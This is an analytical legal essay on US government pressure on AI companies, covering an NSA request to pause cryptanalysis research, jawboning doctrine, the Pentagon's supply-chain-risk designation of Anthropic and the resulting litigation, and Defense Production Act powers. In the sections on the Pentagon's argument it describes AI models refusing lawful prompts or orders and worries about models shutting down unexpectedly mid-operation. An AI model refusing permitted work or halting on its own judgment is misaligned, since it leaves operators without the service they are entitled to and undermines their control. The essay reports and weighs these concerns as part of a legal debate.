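The request's **tone** is hard to judge because nobody has published the request. Both journalists write that officials "asked". The public exchanges were warm. The White House promoted the companies' joint statement of December 5, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called their cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". But Lloyd's and Vullo might have sounded just as friendly in public. A court would want the emails or testimony from whoever was in the meeting.

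On **regulatory authority**, the NSA has no public power to license AI models, but in practice it may have something close to it. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA also belongs to the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year and had signed an agreement with OpenAI. The commission in *Bantam Books* had no formal power to punish either, so this factor probably points towards coercion.

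The evidence mostly suggests, however, that the companies did not **perceive a threat**. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses they found, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That reads like polite disagreement with a pause, which frightened companies would be less likely to publish. In *Vullo*, by contrast, the chairman of the insurance broker Lockton made a distraught call to the NRA about the risk of losing the firm's license.

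Nobody has reported that officials mentioned any **adverse consequences**. A threat need not be explicit, as Vullo herself conceded, but a plaintiff would need evidence that one was implied, such as a remark about a pending contract or the next model's release date.

On the public record, a jawboning claim would probably fail, but several missing facts could change that. The reports don't establish whether the companies complied, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI acted before the NSA asked. Faisal relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If Chen did so before the NSA's request, the restraint was OpenAI's own idea, but if he did so even a day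 later, the request may have prompted it.

The scope of the request also matters, because research and publication have different claims to legal protection. Anthropic had published this kind of work before in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which describes how researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. If officials had pressed the company to withhold such a paper, they would have been targeting speech. The First Amendment less clearly protects against a demand to stop the experiments, although that would keep the same information from the public.

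The government also had a strong reason to ask. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If a private lab finds a flaw in the encryption that protects banks and hospitals, it has no obvious right to decide alone how quickly to look for the next one.

### Why the doctrine protects less than it seems to

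The distributor in *Bantam Books*, the card companies in *Backpage*, the insurers in *Vullo* and the platforms in *Murthy* left it to those they had dropped or restricted to sue the officials. This makes sense because a firm that gives in to pressure has usually decided that it needs the government's goodwill, which a lawsuit would damage. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Vullo*, quoting scholars who argued that intermediaries care less about a message than the speaker does and are less likely to risk a regulator's anger.

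That pattern is a serious problem for a check by refusal. Suppose officials privately persuade an AI company to drop its ban on mass surveillance. The company doesn't sue, because it has chosen to cooperate. The people under surveillance probably never learn of the conversation, and nobody has suppressed their speech. That leaves no plaintiff like the NRA or Backpage to bring the case. Anthropic did sue over its designation, partly on First Amendment grounds, but it had a formal decision to challenge.

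Outsiders who do sue must meet the Court's test in *Murthy*, which requires them to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's speech on it. Most of the plaintiffs in that case could not link their own restrictions to the officials they had sued. Three doctors, for example, complained about restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to White House messages to Facebook. The platforms also had their own reasons to remove such posts, and had begun doing so before the officials' messages started. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence of any plaintiff, but she lost because she wanted an order against future pressure and the pressure had mostly subsided by the time she sued.

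*What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concluded that the decision had made backdoor censorship much harder to challenge. The ruling has a reasonable basis, since a court that presumed pressure behind every corporate decision would blame officials for choices that companies had made freely. But it favors officials who approach firms that already partly agree with them, because it is then harder to prove that pressure caused a firm's decision. Anyone trying to prove that the NSA was behind OpenAI's reported halt in November would face this difficulty.

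A change of administration eventually brought the plaintiffs in *Murthy* limited relief. After President Trump took office in 2025, the Justice Department stopped defending the earlier officials' conduct, as Lawfare recounts, and the parties settled in March 2026. According to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*, the Surgeon General's office and two other federal agencies may not threaten five social media platforms into suppressing protected speech, or direct them to do so, for ten years. The decree covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana. The Louisiana Attorney General presented it as the end of a fight against "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", a phrase from the dissent in *Murthy*. Lawfare replies that the settlement came nowhere near proving that claim.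 The decree does not bind the NSA or the Pentagon, and it gives AI companies no protection.

The NRA also gained little from its own victory. The Supreme Court had left open whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which spares officials from paying damages unless the law was already so clear that every reasonable official would have known the conduct was illegal. In July 2025 the Second Circuit decided that she did. It reasoned that earlier cases had involved pressure on speakers or on businesses that carried their speech, and that no precedent in 2017 and 2018 clearly covered a regulator who pressed insurers over their insurance business in order to hurt a customer's advocacy. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), which urged the Supreme Court to take the case again, objected that the justices had only reaffirmed old law and that the appeals court was treating their decision as new.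 The justices declined on February 23, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reports that they gave no explanation and recorded no dissent, and that the lawsuit was effectively over.

An official who used Vullo's alleged methods today would find it harder to claim immunity, because the 2024 decision covers those methods. But officials can raise the same defense for each new kind of pressure, and pressure on an AI company over how it trains a model would be new. Companies have even less recourse against federal officials. The statute the NRA used allows suits against state officials but not federal ones, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A company under pressure from the NSA could ask a judge to order the agency to stop, but would be unlikely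 to win damages.

The law of jawboning also mostly fails to cover co-optation, in which officials use benefits to win a firm's cooperation. In *Vullo* the Court said that an inducement can be as coercive as a threat, and it quoted the federal government's own lawyers, who saw no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". But Vullo, the official in that case, was offering relief from a penalty that she could otherwise impose. An official who hints at a large new contract or a faster permit takes nothing away from a firm that declines. *Blum* also suggests that a firm can receive a lot of public money before courts treat its private decisions as the government's.

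Finally, a plaintiff must also show how the coercion violated somebody's freedom of speech because, as Justice Jackson stressed in *Vullo*, governments coerce people lawfully every day when they enforce statutes. Jackson thought a claim of retaliation suited the NRA's facts better than one of censorship. In a retaliation case, the official can win by showing that she would have done the same thing regardless of what the plaintiff said. An agency asking for a pause in code-breaking research could easily make that argument, because its worry about encryption doesn't depend on anything the companies have said.

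### The case for letting officials persuade

In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court accepted that an official may criticize a group forcefully and urge others to shun it, and that the government could barely function if it couldn't express views. Voters are supposed to judge such speech at the next election. In *Penthouse v. Meese*, an earlier case about pornographic magazines, a federal appeals court doubted that criticism from the government threatens anyone's rights if no sanction backs it.

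Companies often want the contact too. During the pandemic, Facebook asked the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for reliable information about the virus, and platforms often asked the agency to check specific claims. Before elections, the FBI warned platforms about foreign influence campaigns. If every such conversation could lead to years of litigation, cautious officials would have fewer of them, and companies would learn about some dangers later than they should. Easy contact was valuable in the cryptography case, where the labs voluntarily reported their discoveries and the government then warned everyone else to change their encryption.

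Officials can also take steps to keep a warning from sounding like a threat. When the federal cybersecurity agency CISA forwarded reports of false election posts to platforms, it typically added that it would take no action for or against a company based on the company's decision. Such a statement is easy to add, but its credibility depends on the agency's record. Intelligence officials could include a similar statement when they ask a company to pause research.

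This defense of persuasion is much stronger for public statements than for private ones. The Court noted in *Vullo* that elections are an especially poor check on threats made in private. Secrecy can have a good reason, such as an unpatched flaw in encryption, and VandeHei considers the government's handling of that matter smart and proactive. But he reports that the administration keeps its broader scrutiny of unreleased models secret for reasons that aren't entirely clear. Voters can't approve of or object to officials holding back models if they don't know it's happening.

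### Chatbots, broadcasters and app stores

Several disputes in 2025 raised the question of when a government request becomes a threat. In July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when a user asked them to rate recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal documents and suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law. Missouri had been the lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, and Bailey's office had spent years arguing that federal officials must not pressure technology companies over content.

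Under the four factors, Bailey's letters look far more coercive than anything reported about the NSA. They came from an official who can sue, cited a law that the companies might have broken, and concerned what the chatbots said about a politician. A state has a legitimate interest in whether companies mislead consumers about their products, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and it is hard to see how an answer could defraud the person who asked for it. Courts have not settled the separate question of whether a chatbot's answer counts as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

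That same month another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, showed that a target willing to sue can win. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had demanded records from Media Matters, a group that had published critical reports about Elon Musk's platform X. The court upheld an order blocking the demand because it was probably retaliation. Media Matters was itself the speaker and had a written demand to challenge, so it did not face the main problems in *Murthy*.

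Broadcasters are more exposed, because they need federal licenses. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticized remarks by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel and said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates and needed the commission's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing the program, and ABC suspended it. Carr denied having threatened anyone. After a public backlash, ABC brought Kimmel back within a week. The backlash worked much faster than a court could have, which suggests that publicity may protect a company better than the First Amendment does, though not when the government's request stays secret.

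In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let users report sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the demand. Officials said the app put agents in danger, and Apple cited safety information from law enforcement. Apple again did not sue, but ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued the government that December. Bondi's announcement gave Aaron a named official who had taken credit for a specific removal, which most of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

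### Proposed laws, and the German approach

Members of Congress have proposed legislation to close some of these gaps. The Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act, which would have barred federal employees from using their positions to get lawful speech removed, passed the House in March 2023 but not the Senate. The Censorship Accountability Act, also from 2023, would have closed the gap that *Egbert* left by letting people sue federal employees who violate their First Amendment rights. Senator Rand Paul's Free Speech Protection Act would make agencies report their communications with online platforms. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a JAWBONE Act, meant to give redress to people whom officials censor through private companies.

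Regular reports of contacts would do the most to solve the problem of proof, because a plaintiff could see who had asked for what, and when. They would help least with intelligence agencies, whose requests are the most likely to stay classified. All four proposals concern speech, so none would give an AI company much help against an official who wanted it to drop a restriction on surveillance.

German constitutional law starts from a different question, which is whether the government was entitled to make the statement. In June 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court decided two cases about official warnings. In one, a federal ministry had published a list of wines found to contain diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical, and their bottlers. The court upheld the list because the government may give the public accurate and objective information about a market. In the other, the government had called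 the Osho religious movement "destructive" and "pseudo-religious". The court found that these words violated the state's duty of neutrality towards religions, even though the government had ordered nobody to do anything.

The test was whether the government's words substituted for a formal measure that would have needed legal justification. A German court can therefore find an interference with basic rights without first deciding whether anyone felt threatened. The protected rights also go beyond speech. The wine bottlers relied on their freedom to carry on an occupation, and the German constitution separately protects scientific research. A request to halt cryptography research would fall more easily under those rights than under the First Amendment, although the government could still try to justify it on security grounds. Both German cases concerned public statements, however. A company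 that received a private phone call would still have to prove what the official said and want to take the dispute to court.

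## Excluding a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

When a supplier refuses a request, a government can stop buying from it. In 2026 the Pentagon also tried to make other companies stop dealing with Anthropic. The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Both that court and the appeals court call the Department of Defense the Department of War, its newer name.

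### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work. Military users could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow them.

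In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses term, which would let the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

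The policy is appealing because every supplier works under the same rules, Congress can change them, and officers don't have to remember which vendor forbids what. However, the department's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, often for secret programs, and the law may lag behind the technology. Anthropic argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

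Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, the bans would have restricted the department little in practice, and the quarrel was mainly about who would have the right to decide.

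On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. He did not say Claude was insecure. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

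### The ban, the boycott and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

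Both men also insisted that Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Agencies began obeying within hours. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, announced it was ending all use of the company's products.

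The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designations on March 3 under two different laws. Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5 and the appeals court to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

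Meanwhile, the negotiations went on. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defense authorization act for 2011, when Congress feared that foreign powers could tamper with the military's computer systems through suppliers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

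The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power to the heads of executive agencies generally. It normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond, but an agency head can postpone these for urgent national security reasons. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes the Act as rarely used.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
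|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | to "otherwise subvert" a system | to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where the supplier sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld it, 2–1 |

Challenges to designations under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit in Washington. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in a trial court in San Francisco, where it could also contest Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. It filed the San Francisco case and its D.C. Circuit challenge on March 9.

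The government eventually conceded that neither law authorized the boycott. Its lawyers also played down the designation under the older law. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they assured contractors they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. But Hegseth never withdrew his original announcement, so a contractor that relied on the lawyers' assurance risked losing its military business.

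### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked all the measures on March 26, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. To prove such retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

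Amodei had published a long essay on AI and surveillance in January and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Lin held that such statements were protected even though they overlapped with a contract negotiation. She inferred the motive from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility "through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown.

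The government argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in silence, which is the usual defense to such a claim. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising Claude. This history is weaker evidence than she suggested, since Hegseth had changed the policy in January. The breadth of the response is better evidence against the government's defense, because a contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would drop Anthropic but not why a housing regulator had to drop it too.

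Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that a boycott of business unrelated to the military was regulation, and that the measures would fail even under the looser standard for customers. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

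Lin also found that the designation broke the 2011 law. Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had argued openly about its terms. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael made the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government also violated Anthropic's right to due process by punishing the company without first telling it what the government suspected.

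The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted model in the future. Since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

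Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). But she rejected the argument that Trump's ban exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore gives a company no right to keep a contract if it rejects the terms. The ruling's free-speech protection also depends on Anthropic's public criticism, so a company that rejected terms quietly would have a weaker claim.

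### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, declining in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

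On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Much depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. One can read the word as limited to hostile acts like those listed before it, which would leave out a supplier that negotiates openly. Or one can give it its wider everyday meaning, which includes controlling a thing for one's own ends without ill will.

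The majority evidently took the wider view. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, notes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", so it seems to have meant to cover more than enemies. But reading "manipulate" without any element of malice makes the word "maliciously", earlier in the same list, nearly redundant.

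The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the Act covers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

It also rejected the claim of retaliation, because it traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not to its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes this view in its title. The timing supports this view. Amodei had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years without any such penalty, and Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24 was about the contract. Lin answered that signing would not have protected the company under the theory the government later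 gave her, which was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed.

The D.C. Circuit's case was also narrower. It covered only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, while Lin also considered the ban and the boycott, where the signs of punishment were clearest. The rulings still conflict, because both designations grew out of the same dispute and Hegseth signed them on the same day. As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot make the rest of the government or unrelated businesses stop using it.

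Henderson's dissent concerned the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument in May she said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". Her objection decides the question if the Act requires malice, but not if a well-meaning supplier can also "manipulate" its product.

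### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is an enemy. A military plans its operations around its tools, and commanders must know beforehand that a tool will work for any lawful order. The terms "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are vague, and an officer can't settle what they mean during combat. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Soldiers would then have had to wait for a private executive's permission, though the company may have thought the arrangement flexible.

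There were also smaller warnings. The ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive talking with a Pentagon software vendor questioned Claude's use. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and nobody has shown that it interfered. But a planner could reasonably ask what would happen if the company objected next time.

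The technology makes this harder to rule out. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes Justice Department lawyers describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Tests on expected tasks can't cover every situation in a war. Lin replied, correctly, that other companies' models are just as opaque. But a supplier that considers certain lawful uses wrong has more reason to train its next model against them than a supplier that accepts every lawful use. It is therefore reasonable for a defense ministry to consider whether it trusts a supplier.

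Ending Anthropic's own contract would also have left Claude in products that other contractors sell to the military, which a designation does cover. Lin noted that this reason for a designation does not appear in Michael's memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors.

Joel Thayer, who supported the government before the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty and contractors' lack of accountability to voters are strong reasons to keep Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems, even before anything has gone wrong, but they don't justify forbidding an airline to use Claude for its emails.

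### Anthropic's reply and the petition for rehearing

Anthropic replies that it never had the control the Pentagon feared. It says that a delivered model doesn't change, and that it can't switch the model off or see the prompts. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department decides whether to install it. The bans were promises the department made as a customer. If it found them unacceptable, it could have ended the contract with Anthropic's help, without needing a law against sabotage.

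This is a good answer to the fear of a remote shutdown but a weaker one to the worry about training, because a model can refuse an order without anyone at the company intervening.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

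A recent ruling supports the complaint about notice. In August, in *Hesai*, a case about the label "Chinese military company", the same court held that the government must generally warn a company and share its unclassified evidence before labeling the company a security risk, unless the matter is truly urgent. That exception seems hard to justify for Claude, because the Pentagon planned to keep using it for up to six months.

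On November 20, before the full court had decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would rehear it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

### What exclusion achieved, and what refusal cost

Excluding Anthropic did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for. Anthropic kept both bans, and the department began removing a model whose abilities its secretary had praised. If officials really feared tampering, removing the model was a benefit in itself. Otherwise, the exclusion made sense only as pressure for a better deal or as a warning to other suppliers, the value called R in the earlier calculation.

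Lin found direct evidence of the warning. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

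The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the warning. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure how it applies to them. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. It is hard to measure how far other companies have softened their terms, because there is no refusal to count when a company decides not to ask for a restriction.

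Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters reported that by September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation and to news reports from April and June that its revenue was growing.

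Some investors had contacted Anthropic with the same worries as its customers. Even so, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, the company was preparing a public share offering that Reuters described as highly anticipated.

Anthropic could probably afford to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company said the full set of measures would cost it billions in 2026 alone. The boycott and the government-wide ban lasted only 27 days before Lin blocked them, so, as she pointed out, Anthropic's finances after that date are little evidence of the harm the measures would have done. A young company that sold mainly to defense contractors might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

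## Orders to supply and orders to withhold

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it began giving up a product it valued. A formal order can instead make a firm supply a product it has refused to provide, or stop it from supplying other people until it gives in. In February 2026 the US government threatened to order Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. In June it ordered the company to withhold two new models from foreign nationals.

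### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the Korean War. The act originally let the president requisition private property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The president therefore can't use the act to take an AI model from its owner, but he can still give the owner orders, offer it money, or demand information from it.

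Orders come under Title I, which contains two different powers. With a **priority order**, the government requires a firm to fill its order before other customers' orders for something the firm already sells. An AI company short of computing power would have to answer the military's requests before anyone else's. The government regularly uses these orders in defense procurement, including for software, and Rozenshtein calls the authority well established in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

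The **allocation power**, together with a power to compel contracts, goes much further. The president can make any firm he finds capable accept and perform a contract, and can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. It has otherwise barely used the power since the 1950s, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

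According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government can therefore compel a company to supply a product partly because the product is scarce, which fits the argument against treating a company's refusal to supply as a check on the government. Hegseth had made such a finding harder to justify for Claude. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

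A company has few grounds for rejecting an order. Commerce Department regulations let it turn down a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the department can override either exception. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier lab, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, a process that can take only days.

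Before 2026 the government had used the act only mildly on AI companies. An order from President Biden relied on Title VII, which covers the collection of information, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but no company had to make or sell anything. Republicans called the order overreach, and the government later rescinded it. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, had nevertheless argued that the act's application to AI could be substantial.

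Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend them for five years but confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies himself, so that limit would be a modest obstacle to compelling an AI lab. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found DPA money still going to a gas pipeline in late October, after the expiry date, but that alone doesn't establish that the power to compel survived.

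### Could the act have produced a Claude without limits?

Hegseth never published a draft order. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Rozenshtein points out that this could mean either dropping the bans in the contract or retraining the model, and that the law treats these very differently.

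**Dropping the bans.** The government could argue that Claude without the bans is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the terms of sale would change. The allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them, and that the act doesn't clearly require a firm to supply something it doesn't make. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither argument was a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad language on allocation arguably favors the government.

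Facts that came out in court further strengthen the government's case. The bans existed only in the contract, so an order to drop them would not have changed any software. Anthropic also gave the military looser terms, which makes it harder to argue that its terms define the product.

**Retraining the model.** A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government has some support in the act's wording, which defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency also believe they can make firms accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily produce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give them that power. The Supreme Court has recently demanded such clarity when the executive claims vast powers, and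 it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs partly because the law wasn't clear enough.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure. The Pentagon would have had a better case, because it could have used an explicit power to compel production. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing the company to remove Claude's limits would make it express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects training.

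A supply order has some advantages over what the Pentagon did instead. Congress wrote the statute, the firm gets paid, and its other customers can carry on as before. But Congress has to keep renewing the statute, and might not if the government uses it adversarially. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports. Lee and colleagues add that compelling a company to remove its safeguards is itself an extraordinary act of technology regulation.

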